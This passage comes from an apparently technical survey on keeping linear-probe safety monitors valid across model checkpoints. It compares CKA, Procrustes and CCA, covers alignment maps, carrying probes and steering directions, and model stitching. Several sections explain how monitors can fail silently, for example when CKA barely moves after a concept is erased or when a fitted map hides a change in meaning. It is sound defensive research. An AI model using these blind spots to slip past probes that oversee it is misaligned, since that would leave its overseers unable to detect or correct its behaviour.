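Because the coordinates are independent, XᵀX is n times a matrix with 10, 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. XᵀY and YᵀY are both n times the same matrix with 10, 5 and 0. The factors of n cancel, which leaves

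CKA = (10² + 5²) / (√(10² + 5² + 1²) · √(10² + 5²)) = √(125/126) ≈ 0.996

Procrustes similarity = (10 + 5) / (√16 · √15) = √(15/16) ≈ 0.97

mean CCA = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67

CKA squares the variances, so the concept contributes only 1 part in 126, compared with 1 part in 16 in the Procrustes formula, which is its share of the total variance. CCA rescales every direction to the same size, so the concept counts as much as either of the others. The same applies when coordinates are correlated. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, write both CKA and CCA as sums of overlaps between the main directions of the two layers. CKA weights each overlap by the variances along the two directions, while CCA weights all overlaps equally.

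Scores from the CCA variants are less consistent. PWCCA is about 0.84 if the weights come from the old checkpoint but 1 if they come from the new one, where the deleted coordinate has a weight of zero. SVCCA is 1 if the developer keeps only enough directions to cover 90% of the variance, since this removes the concept before the comparison. Even mean CCA is 1 if the software drops the empty column and divides by two instead of three.

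Other changes to the same toy layer give very different scores:

| Change at the new checkpoint | CKA | Procrustes | Mean CCA | Effect on the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer rotates | 1 | 1 | 1 | Moved |
| The concept coordinate becomes zero | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.67 | Erased |
| The concept reverses for 5% of inputs | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | Changed meaning |
| 1% of inputs move 100 units along the first coordinate | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.77 | None |

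The third row assumes that the concept has the value +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half, and that the 5% all switch from −1 to +1. These 5% are the disputed examples, and the network's answer has changed on all of them, yet CKA falls by only about 0.001. In the last row, CKA falls to 0.10 even though the concept coordinate has not changed, because the 1% of inputs that moved now dominate the new layer's variance.

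Real layers can have the same problem permanently, because a few coordinates may be far larger than the rest. If the toy layer has a fourth coordinate with a variance of 1,000 and further training deletes the other three, CKA is 0.99994 and Procrustes similarity is 0.99, while mean CCA is 0.25. Dividing each coordinate by its old standard deviation, as Tsatsos did, helps here too. All four variances are then 1, and deleting three coordinates lowers CKA to 0.5. However, the rescaled score depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the layer before rescaling can change it.

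### CKA and function come apart

In the last row of the table, moving a subset of the toy layer's inputs together has a large effect on the CKA score. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) showed the same weakness in trained networks in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They found that in many cases they could easily change a layer's CKA score without much change in what the model did.

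Ordinary further training can cause the opposite failure, in which the score stays high despite a loss of function. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) tracked networks that label image regions as they learned new classes. In the later layers of two networks trained with methods meant to limit forgetting, CKA showed only a minor change. A stitching test, which connects the old and new networks and measures how well the combination works, showed severe damage in the same layers. Both measures showed hardly any change in the first four layers.

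*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) optimised artificial data to resemble brain recordings. CKA could come close to 1 even when the artificial data did not encode the variables of the animal's task as the recordings did. No single cut-off worked for every dataset. On a Procrustes-based score, 0.5 might be enough for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8.

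### Benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed that a similarity index should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and largely insensitive to changes that don't. The paper tested this on BERT, an early language model that is tiny by current standards.

To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components (the main directions of variation) of BERT's last-layer activations one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a linear probe could read the sentiment of a sentence. Its accuracy started at 80%, where chance is 50%.

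| Index | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA did best here but failed the other requirement. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT that differed only in random seed than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA separated layers well, and Procrustes fell between PWCCA and CKA on both tests.

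The 97% figure probably makes CKA look worse than it would on successive checkpoints. A fine-tuned network starts from the old weights and normally stays much closer to them than a network trained from a different seed would, so a developer can set a stricter threshold. The ranking of the indices still follows from their formulas.

In another experiment, closer to further training, they fine-tuned 100 copies of a single pretrained BERT with different seeds. The copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences but very differently on a set of misleading ones. Distances measured on the ordinary sentences partly predicted the differences in accuracy on the misleading ones, with a rank correlation of 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. When the pretraining seed also varied, no index reached a rank correlation of 0.25 on either of two other sets of difficult sentences.

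*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later and much larger benchmark, applied six tests to 24 indices, using 14 kinds of network for language, images and graphs. No index did well everywhere. CKA ranked first for language but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

In the ReSi test that comes closest to a change of meaning, Klabunde and colleagues added a shortcut to the training data, an artificial clue that gave away the correct label more reliably for some groups of networks than for others. Networks in the same group should then score as more similar to each other than to networks in other groups. For one image network, CKA and Procrustes separated the groups perfectly. For BERT, on a scale where 1 is perfect, CKA scored 0.38, Procrustes 0.43 and PWCCA 0.32. Three indices that check whether inputs have the same nearest neighbours in both layers did best, at 0.64. The index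 with the best overall rank for language was therefore poor at separating language models by the features they relied on.

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) reports the newest results on ReSi. Its index, AD-CKA, turns each layer's table of similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input, multiplies the tables of several layers together, and applies CKA to the products. Two inputs are strongly linked if a walk with one step per layer is likely to lead from one to the other. On a sentiment task, AD-CKA had a correlation of 0.43 with differences in accuracy between copies of BERT, compared with −0.06 for ordinary CKA. For SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.58 for AD-CKA and 0.48 for CKA. On one of the two sets of difficult sentences where the 2021 indices had stayed below 0.25, AD-CKA reached 0.41.

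These gains are partly due to the choice of layers. Layers spread across the network worked best for predicting accuracy, and the deepest layers worked best for predicting individual outputs. Combining layers also makes the index less useful for checking a probe, because the score no longer shows which layers changed.

### Few inputs and wide layers

CKA can be high for two layers that have nothing to do with each other. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared matrices of random numbers. As they added columns while keeping 1,024 rows, ordinary CKA climbed towards 1. They also give an approximate formula, which for two random layers of width d and n inputs simplifies to

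expected CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1)

For a layer of width 4,096, this baseline is about 0.95 with 200 inputs, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations are less evenly spread than random numbers, so their baseline is usually lower, but ordinary CKA is still unreliable with a small set of anchor examples. Much of the inflation comes from the dot product of each input with itself. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this and stayed near zero in the same experiments.

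Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any index:

1. Compute the score of the two layers as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each old activation is paired with the new activation for some other input, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the original. For a 5% significance level, the 191st from the bottom is the threshold τ.
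4. Report max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ)).

If the threshold τ is 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.50 after rescaling. When a developer searches many pairs of layers and reports the best match, chance inflates the maximum further. To correct for this, the developer can repeat the search over many shuffles, applying the same shuffle to every layer each time, and set the threshold from the resulting maxima.

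Gröger and colleagues used this to re-examine the claim that image and language models become more alike as they grow. In 204 pairs of models, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for an index that compares nearest neighbours, because its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and inputs but not on layer width.

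Calibration is less useful for comparing two checkpoints of one network. Shuffling tests whether the layers are related at all, which is rarely in doubt after ordinary fine-tuning. The reference pair from the procedure above is a better guide to whether they have changed more than usual. Shuffling must also keep grouped inputs together. If the inputs include ten rewordings of each request, shuffling them individually breaks up the groups, and the 5% significance level is no longer guaranteed.

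The number of inputs needed depends on the index. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000. Activations for that many inputs may not fit in memory, and *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes how to estimate CKA from small batches. Storing only some of the coordinates, or a random projection of them, also saves space, but Kang and colleagues show that this lowers CKA and CCA, so two similar layers can look different.

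### Narrowing an index to one concept

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain why a general index says so little about one concept. Take any list z of target values, one for each input. Fit the best linear readout for z to each checkpoint, w for the old and v for the new, and take the dot product of their scores:

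decoding similarity = (Xw) · (Yv)

Averaging this over random targets and scaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives exactly linear CKA, provided that the fit penalises only the size of the readout's weights. A different penalty gives CCA. A real concept is just one of these targets, so it has a negligible effect on the average.

One remedy is to use the concept's own labels as z instead of averaging, as Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons that test a specific hypothesis. In the toy layer, with the old third coordinate as the target, the readout fitted to the new checkpoint is zero, so the decoding similarity also falls to zero, whereas CKA falls by only 0.004. When there are equal numbers of positive and negative labels and the readouts are fitted with CKA's penalty, each readout points from the average negative activation to the average positive one.

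This version needs labels, so it loses the main advantage of an index and is close to refitting a probe at each checkpoint. It also compares the two readouts' scores on each input. A developer can fit both readouts on clear cases and then check the disputed examples, where a change of meaning should appear.

Harvey and colleagues also define a worst-case score, the lowest decoding similarity over all possible targets. When there are more inputs than coordinates, some targets can't be decoded from the new layer at all, so this score is zero or below even for two identical checkpoints. It therefore can't be used in practice to find a lost concept.

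The developer can also keep the index and change the inputs. In the toy layer, suppose the developer chooses inputs that are alike in everything except the concept, so that the variances of the first two coordinates drop to 1 and 0.5 while the concept's stays at 1. Deleting the concept then lowers CKA to 0.75 instead of 0.996. Sets of such inputs tend to be small, so the developer would need the debiased version of CKA.

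For each test image, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) generates another that the first network represents in nearly the same way, then computes CKA on the generated images. These images reveal differences in what the two networks disregard, which ordinary images may not. The CKA scores could differ considerably from stitching scores on the same kind of images, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

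### What a score implies for a single concept

A high Procrustes similarity does give a guarantee, but usually a weak one. Let s be the normalised similarity and f the share of the old layer's variance that lies along the probe's direction. The mismatch left after the best rotation is 2(1 − s), and at worst all of it falls on that one direction. So some linear readout of the new checkpoint reproduces the old probe's scores on these inputs, losing at most this fraction of their variance:

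largest possible loss = 2(1 − s) / f

If s is 0.99 and the concept accounts for 10% of the variance, the loss is at most 20%. If the concept accounts for 0.1%, the bound is 2,000%, which rules out nothing. For that concept, s would have to exceed 0.9995 to rule out complete erasure. In a layer of width 4,096, the average direction accounts for only 0.024% of the variance.

Mean CCA has a similar limit. In a layer of that width, the score can be 0.999 even if four directions have been lost completely, and any of them could be the concept. Even a perfect score on any of these indices doesn't show that the network still uses the concept, or that a frozen probe still works, since the layer may have rotated. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) stresses that CKA and Procrustes concern what linear readouts can recover, and were never meant to show that two systems work the same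 way internally.

A low CKA or Procrustes score does not prove erasure, as the inputs that moved in the toy layer show. Uneven rescaling can also lower these scores without erasing anything. If a layer has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and further training swaps the variances, CKA falls to 0.02, although a linear readout can still recover everything it could before. A low CCA score is stronger evidence of loss, provided there are many more inputs than coordinates, because no invertible linear map can cause it. But the lost directions may have carried only noise.

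The indices are more useful for deciding where to use labeled examples. Suppose a developer has saved 50 checkpoints of a network with 32 layers. Testing every layer at every checkpoint would take 1,600 probe tests for each concept, but computing debiased CKA between successive checkpoints requires only unlabeled inputs. If CKA drops suddenly at one layer, compared with the usual drift there, the developer can test that layer's old probes first. Computing mean CCA or Procrustes similarity as well helps to distinguish a real loss of similarity from a drop caused by a few inputs or coordinates whose activations have grown very large.

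CKA can also suggest which layer to examine when a successor has a different number of layers and the layer numbers no longer match. The developer compares the old probe's layer with every layer of the new network, calibrates the maximum score, and fits new probes at the two or three best matches. Layers with high scores still need some randomly chosen probe tests, because deleting a low-variance concept barely changes CKA.

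## Fitting a map between checkpoints and carrying the readout across it

A developer who has run the same texts through both checkpoints can use the paired activations to fit an alignment map, a function that estimates the old checkpoint's activation from the new one's. The developer can then apply the old probe to that estimate. Fitting the map requires no labels, and the same map can be used for every probe at that layer and token position.

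### The procedure

1. Run several thousand ordinary, unlabelled texts through both checkpoints and record the activations at the probe's layer and token position. Set aside about a fifth of the texts for testing, and leave out the anchor examples.
2. Subtract each checkpoint's mean activation, m_old or m_new, from its activations. As before, stack the results into X (old) and Y (new), with one row per text.
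3. Fit a matrix A that turns each centred new activation y into a close approximation, Ay, of the centred old activation x for the same text.
4. For a new input with activation h, compute A(h − m_new) + m_old and apply the old probe to the result.

Step 4 adds no cost when the monitor runs, because multiplying it out gives an ordinary linear probe:

w′ = Aᵀw and b′ = b + w·(m_old − A m_new)

### Three ways to fit the map

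The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. It looks for the A with the smallest total squared error, which expands to

‖X − YAᵀ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYAᵀ)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on A, since rotating Y does not change its size. Now take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and Σ has the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … on its diagonal. A trace stays the same when its first factor moves to the end, so

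tr(XᵀYAᵀ) = tr(ΣZ) = Σσᵢzᵢᵢ, with Z = VᵀAᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and is therefore orthogonal itself, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every zᵢᵢ equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and gives

A = UVᵀ

The maximum is the sum of the singular values, the same ‖XᵀY‖* that appears in the Procrustes distance.

Suppose the old centred activations are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the probe reads the second coordinate, with w = (0, 1) and b = 0. Further training rotates every activation 30° anticlockwise, so (2, 0) becomes (1.73, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−0.5, 0.87). The frozen probe's scores for these two inputs change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 0.87, so it now ranks them in the wrong order.

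XᵀY has the rows (6.93, 4) and (−1, 1.73), which are perpendicular and have lengths 8 and 2. In its singular value decomposition, U is therefore the identity, the singular values are 8 and 2, and the rows of Vᵀ are the rows of XᵀY scaled to length 1. This gives A = UVᵀ the rows (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), which is a 30° clockwise rotation. The carried probe is w′ = Aᵀw = (−0.5, 0.87), and it restores the scores of 0 and 1.

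Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large entries. It minimises ‖X − YAᵀ‖² + α‖A‖², and the solution is

A = XᵀY(YᵀY + αI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and the developer chooses α by trying several values on the held-out texts. Substituting this A into w′ = Aᵀw gives

w′ = (YᵀY + αI)⁻¹Yᵀ(Xw)

which is a ridge regression of the old probe's scores, Xw, on the new activations. Carrying a probe across a ridge map is therefore the same as fitting a new probe with the old probe's scores as its labels, and the new probe inherits the old one's mistakes.

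The ridge penalty shrinks directions with little variance the most. In the toy layer, the three coordinates have variances of 10, 5 and 1. If nothing has changed between checkpoints and α equals the number of texts, ridge multiplies these coordinates by 0.91, 0.83 and 0.5. A probe for the third coordinate keeps its AUC, but every score moves halfway towards the average, so fewer positives may reach the old threshold.

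A map based on CCA lies between the other two. It rescales each checkpoint's activations until all directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1 (whitening), rotates the whitened new activations onto the whitened old ones, and then undoes the old whitening:

A = C_old^(1/2) Q C_new^(−1/2)

C_old and C_new are the two covariance matrices, and the rotation Q matches the pairs of directions that CCA finds. Ordinary regression (ridge with α = 0) has the same formula but also multiplies each pair by its correlation ρᵢ. This difference matters if further training replaces the concept with unrelated noise of the same variance.

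| Map | Changes it can undo | Carried scores if noise replaces the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | Rotation and reflection | Noise with the usual spread |
| Ridge | Any invertible linear change, with some shrinkage | Nearly constant |
| Whiten, rotate, undo | Any invertible linear change, without shrinkage | Noise with the usual spread |

An operator would probably notice a probe that returns the same score for everything. Noise with a normal-looking spread is harder to spot.

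Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared all three maps on 56 pairings of language models from different families. For each word, they took the direction at a given layer that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted the maps on 6,000 words, then used them to carry over the directions for 300 other words. They added these directions to the receiving model's activations and compared the side effects on about 2,500 further words with those of the receiving model's own directions. At middle layers, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 for a rotation, 0.85 for ridge and 0.84 for the whitening map. The rotation's correlation was 92% of ridge's, and nearly all of the remaining gap came from rescaling directions.

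Murphy and Brostow also give a reason why rotations might be enough. The transformers they studied normalise the residual stream before each layer uses it. With the most common form of normalisation, a rotation combined with one overall change of scale is the only linear change that later weights can compensate for exactly. But this argument assumes that the network's behaviour stays the same, and further training usually changes it.

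The amount of text may matter more than the choice of map. In a layer of width 4,096, a rotation has 8.4 million free parameters and a general linear map has 16.8 million. With 1,000 texts, the centred activations vary along at most 999 directions. In the remaining directions, ridge regression sets the map to zero, and the Procrustes solution is an arbitrary rotation. Two checkpoints of one network share their coordinates, so a developer with little text can penalise ‖A − I‖² instead of ‖A‖², which leaves the unseen directions unchanged.

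### Why a steering direction crosses by a different rule

Developers also use directions to change what a network does. A steering direction is a vector δ that they add to the activations, for example to make a model answer in French. Let F be a map fitted from old activations to new ones, the opposite way to A. Adding δ to an old activation x moves its mapped counterpart from Fx to F(x + δ) = Fx + Fδ, so the steering direction becomes

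δ′ = Fδ

A probe w has to give the same score as before. Since the reverse map A gives x ≈ Ay, the score is w·x ≈ w·(Ay) = (Aᵀw)·y, so the new probe is w′ = Aᵀw. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, derived both rules for sparse autoencoders, which have one direction for detecting each feature and another for writing it back.

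Suppose further training doubles the second coordinate of every activation and changes nothing else. The old activation (3, 4) becomes (3, 8). A steering direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), because a push along the second coordinate now has to be twice as long. A probe w = (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.5), and its score for this activation is 3 + 4 = 7 at both checkpoints. If the developer instead doubled the probe's second coordinate, as with the steering direction, the probe would be (1, 2) and the new score would be 19.

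The rules give the same result when the map is a rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. A uniform change of scale alters only the length of the result. With ridge maps, the developer has to fit A and F separately, because each one shrinks the activations and neither is the inverse of the other. Chen and colleagues instead train both maps together, with a penalty when applying one and then the other doesn't recover the original activations.

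### Which readouts survive a change of coordinates

The rule for linear probes always yields another linear probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, asked which other kinds of readout have this property. They considered two networks that give identical output scores on every input. If the output scores are a linear function of the last layer, and the activations and output weights use all of that layer's dimensions, an invertible linear map must relate the two last layers. When the output layer also has constant terms, the map can include a shift, which makes it affine.

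If g is the affine map from old to new activations, a readout f must be replaced by f(g⁻¹(h)) to keep its scores, where h is the new activation. Lee and Kondor consider families of continuous readouts that form a finite-dimensional linear space. They prove that the only nonzero families that contain the replacement for each of their readouts, whatever the map g, are the polynomials of degree at most d, for some fixed d. The first useful case is d = 1, which gives linear probes with a constant term.

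For example, rotating the coordinates by 45° turns the degree-2 readout h₁h₂ into half the difference of two squares, which is still a polynomial of degree 2 but no longer a single product. A readout restricted to a fixed list of terms can therefore fail even when the information is intact. In one experiment, quadratic readouts with all their terms reproduced their scores almost exactly after 20 random affine changes, but a readout limited to 50 terms chosen in the old coordinates did far worse than predicting the average.

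The theorem does not rule out small neural networks as probes, because it covers only families that are linear spaces and these networks don't form one. Such a network can absorb an affine change in its first layer. The exact argument also applies only to the last layer of networks with the same outputs. Most probes read middle layers, and further training changes the outputs, so an affine map between checkpoints is an approximation that needs to be tested.

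### Crossing between model families

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) provides the best evidence on carrying probes and steering directions under the same conditions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps between each pair of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in both directions, on 12,800 snippets of Wikipedia text. They then carried probes and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment across each map, which gives 12 cases. A carried probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe. A carried steering direction had 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction, a smaller share than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases.

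When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma by the steering rule, which is the wrong rule for probes, the share of above-chance AUC fell to between −10% and 17%. A Procrustes map, for which the rules are the same, did about as well as ridge in ten cases and clearly worse in the two that carried sentiment into Gemma.

The 81–91% figure overstates how well the carried probes work, because AUC near 1 changes little even when separation changes a lot. Measured by d′, the probes kept only 65–79% of their separation. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a probe with an AUC of 0.97 detects 63% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate. If it loses a third of its d′, it keeps 84% of its above-chance AUC but detects only 29% of positives at the same false-positive rate.

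The advantage over steering is also less certain on this scale, because it holds in 9 cases instead of 11. Comparing a share of AUC with a share of steering effect is approximate, and the 12 cases come from just three models. Nine cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

Carrying a readout between model families is harder than carrying it between checkpoints. Families can differ in width, tokeniser and training data, and a frozen probe may not even have the right number of entries for the new model. Two checkpoints share all their coordinates and usually much of what they have learned. Tsatsos found a cosine similarity of 0.79–0.96 between activations for the same prompt before and after distillation, even though the training was heavy. He also cites a case in which directions that detected a hidden backdoor worked across several models trained from the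 same base model, but not across models trained from different ones.

Lee and Kondor's results follow the same pattern. The two carried 11 probes from Qwen2.5-7B to other models without labels and reported results for five. AUC was 0.77–0.97 within the Qwen family and 0.67–0.97 on Mistral-7B, where the probe for attempts to bypass safety training (jailbreaks) fell from 0.97 to 0.67.

Models of different sizes within a family are an intermediate case. Bello, Das and colleagues (*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, 2025) propose that an affine map links any two models with the same tokeniser and training data, and they used such maps to steer larger models with directions from smaller ones. Chen and colleagues found that a probe from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model did about as well on the mapped activations of a 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained on the larger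 model. But steering directions that set the language of a reply transferred well between two Gemma models for some languages and poorly for others.

### Repairing stale probes without labels

Duan tested the method on its likely main use, repairing probes after an update. He fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, using unlabelled prompts that did not overlap with his test data. He compared five options, in order of increasing effort: leaving the probe alone, fitting a map, recalibrating the scores, training on a few labels, and retraining fully. An option counted as a repair if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70.

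Of 216 cases, 105 needed no repair. A map repaired the other 111, so Duan never needed a label. The personal-information probes were the most damaged, and 51 of their 54 cases needed repair. Their AUC when frozen had fallen by 0.13–0.15, depending on the update, and the best map restored it to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmful-request probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951 originally.

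As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted to shuffled pairs, in which each new activation was matched with the old activation of a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse. The random rotation is a weak control because it would ruin almost any probe. The shuffled pairs are more informative because they keep the same prompts and show that the repair depends on matching each activation with its own counterpart.

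A probe counted as repaired if its AUC was above 0.70, which is a low standard. A harmful-request probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 already met it, so for such a probe the recovered AUC values are more informative than the result "all 111 repaired". Recalibration that only shifts or stretches the scores cannot change AUC, so the finding that no case needed recalibration is uninformative. After fitting a map, a developer should still check the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

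The experiment also covers only light fine-tuning of two models. Duan's refitted probes had already shown that the distinctions mostly survived this fine-tuning, which is when a map should work. The test sets did not separate disputed examples from the rest, so the results do not show whether a repaired probe keeps its old meaning on them.

### Carrying a goal to a new world-model

De Blanc's 2011 proposal is the same kind of repair, applied to an agent's goal. The agent's old and new models of the world each have a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix S gives the probability of each sensation in each state. The actions and sensations are the same in both models. The procedure has four steps:

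1. Define a map φ from new states to old ones. It can be uncertain, so each new state gets a probability distribution over the old states. Define a second map ψ from old states to new ones.
2. Measure how well each model can simulate the other. To predict an action in the new model, translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the action there, and translate the result back with ψ. This should match the new model's own prediction, so ψT_oldˣφ should be close to T_newˣ. In the other direction, φT_newˣψ should be close to T_oldˣ. Sensations should match as well, with S_oldφ close to S_new and S_newψ close to S_old.
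3. Add up the mismatches, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), and adjust φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities. If u lists the old utilities, the new ones are φᵀu.

The last formula is the rule for carrying a probe. A utility function, like a probe, reads a value from a state, so the transpose of the map from new states to old ones carries it across. The two cases differ mainly in how the map is fitted. A developer can get matching activations by running the same text through both checkpoints, but de Blanc's agent has no list of matching states and has to infer them from how its two models behave.

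For the corridor that turns out to have five cells instead of four, de Blanc's program started from random maps and adjusted them step by step. In the best of ten runs, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, the second and fourth cells mapped to the old second and third, and the middle cell was split almost equally between those two. The new utilities are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. If it had wanted the old second cell, the new utilities would have been 0, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with the middle cell acquiring half the value.

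De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It handles only finite models and is too slow for large ones. His program also found several local optima, so a different run could give the agent a different goal.

A deeper objection is that the procedure doesn't use the goal when fitting the map. Suppose the agent values an original painting but not a perfect copy, and the two lead to the same sensations and respond to actions in the same way. Swapping them in φ and ψ leaves the total mismatch unchanged, so the procedure may transfer the value to the copy. De Blanc required the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on their state labels, so the labels can't be used to break the tie. Someone would have to supply examples of what the agent is meant to value.

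The procedure also returns a goal when the old concept has no counterpart in the new model. The probabilities for each new state must sum to 1, so every new state maps to something in the old model, and an agent that valued the happiness of ghosts would end up valuing something else. A large remaining mismatch could serve as a warning, but de Blanc does not propose a threshold at which the agent should stop. These objections are weaker when the two models are nearly identical, which is also when a goal or a probe is easiest to carry over.

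### What a map cannot restore

A map is meant to restore the old reading, but it cannot recover a distinction that is gone from the new activations, because they are its only input. If requests about weapons were usually harmful in the text used for fitting, however, a ridge map can predict the old harm scores from the topic alone. The carried probe will then appear to work, because it beats chance on a typical test, but it will fail on harmless questions about weapons.

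The map may lose a distinction that survives further training. Procrustes must fit one rotation to all directions and weights errors by variance, while ridge regression shrinks the weakest directions of the new layer. Reducing the layer to its principal components before fitting makes this worse. In an artificial test, Lee and Kondor embedded a concept in two spaces and added up to 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation. Probes carried by regression on the full activations stayed at 99% accuracy, but those carried through the principal components fell from nearly 100% to 57%, where chance is 50%. Duan attributes the fragility of his personal-information probes to low variance, yet his maps restored them. If he is right, a map can sometimes preserve a low-variance distinction.

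Lee and Kondor propose mapping only the directions that a chosen set of probes reads. A concept outside the set then fails visibly, whereas a full map may carry it without indicating whether the result can be trusted. On Mistral, a probe for privacy violations that was not in the set had an AUC of 0.93 with the full map and 0.68 with the restricted one. The full map therefore did carry the probe, but there was no evidence in advance that it would. A developer who needs to carry a particular probe can include it in the set, and the two approaches gave the same results for included probes.

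Whether a map reveals a change of meaning depends on the text used to fit it. In the toy monitor from the first section, suppose the layer rotates and the network also comes to treat the data-breach question as harmful. A map fitted on plenty of other text undoes only the rotation. The carried probe then scores the bomb request 4, the breach question 3 and the cake recipe −1, compared with 4, 0 and −1 originally, so the change is visible. A map fitted on those three requests alone can hide the change by reproducing the old scores exactly, because an affine map of the plane can send any three points not on a line to any other three.

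The same can happen in a real layer. With 1,000 anchor examples and 4,096 coordinates, regression with a negligible penalty can normally reproduce every old score, whatever the new checkpoint has learned. The anchor examples therefore have to stay out of the fitting set. A very large fitting set can also hide the change if it contains many questions about data breaches and other coordinates distinguish them from other questions. The probe then still applies the old definition, which its operator may want, but it no longer reflects what the network treats as harmful.

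### Using the fitting error as a warning

The usual measure of fit is the share of the old activations' variance that the map reproduces on held-out text, R² = 1 − ‖X − YAᵀ‖² / ‖X‖². It has the same blind spot as a similarity index. If further training erases the third coordinate of the toy layer, R² is still 15/16, or 0.94. A better measure for one concept uses only the probe's scores:

R²_probe = 1 − Σ(old score − carried score)² / Σ(old score − mean old score)²

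This falls to 0 in the same example. It needs no labels, only the old scores.

Sadeghi and Becker's results show why both measures should be computed on text about the concept. Their maps had an R² of 0.48–0.70 on held-out Wikipedia text but only 0.13–0.47 on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Even so, a probe could still work when the map had a low R² for the whole layer. The map with the lowest R², 0.13 on the truthfulness texts, carried a probe that kept 88% of the above-chance AUC.

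A developer can turn this into a check:

1. Compute R²_probe on held-out ordinary text and on the anchor examples.
2. Do the same for a reference pair of earlier checkpoints, to find the normal level of error.
3. On the anchor examples, average the difference between carried and old scores separately for clear positives, clear negatives and disputed examples.

If the error is high on all the anchor examples but normal on ordinary text, the fitting set may contain too little text about the concept. An easy next step is to add unlabelled text about the concept and fit the map again. If the error stays high, the distinction may have faded or changed in a way that a linear map cannot capture, and labels are needed to tell which. High error on only the disputed examples suggests that the concept's meaning has changed, particularly if their scores all move in the same direction.

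Even when the error is small, the network may no longer use the distinction, because the error only measures how well the carried probe agrees with the old one on those inputs. A different method fits the map through the network's later layers, so that they must still work when given the map's output, but it has limitations of its own.

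## Joining two checkpoints with a stitching layer

An alignment map can reproduce most of a layer's activations and still lose information that the later layers use. Model stitching checks for this by running those later layers on the map's output. A developer takes the lower layers of one checkpoint and the upper layers of another, trains a small stitching layer to connect them, and measures how much performance the joined network loses. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique for image classifiers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), to find out whether two networks capture the same information.

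### Building a stitched network

Researchers call the checkpoint that supplies the lower layers the sender and the one that supplies the upper layers the receiver.

1. Choose a layer and cut both checkpoints there. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers above it.
2. Freeze both parts, so that training cannot change their weights.
3. Put a stitching layer S between them. This is usually a single affine map, the same for every token.
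4. Train S and nothing else.
5. Test the joined network on held-out inputs and compare it with the receiver on its own.

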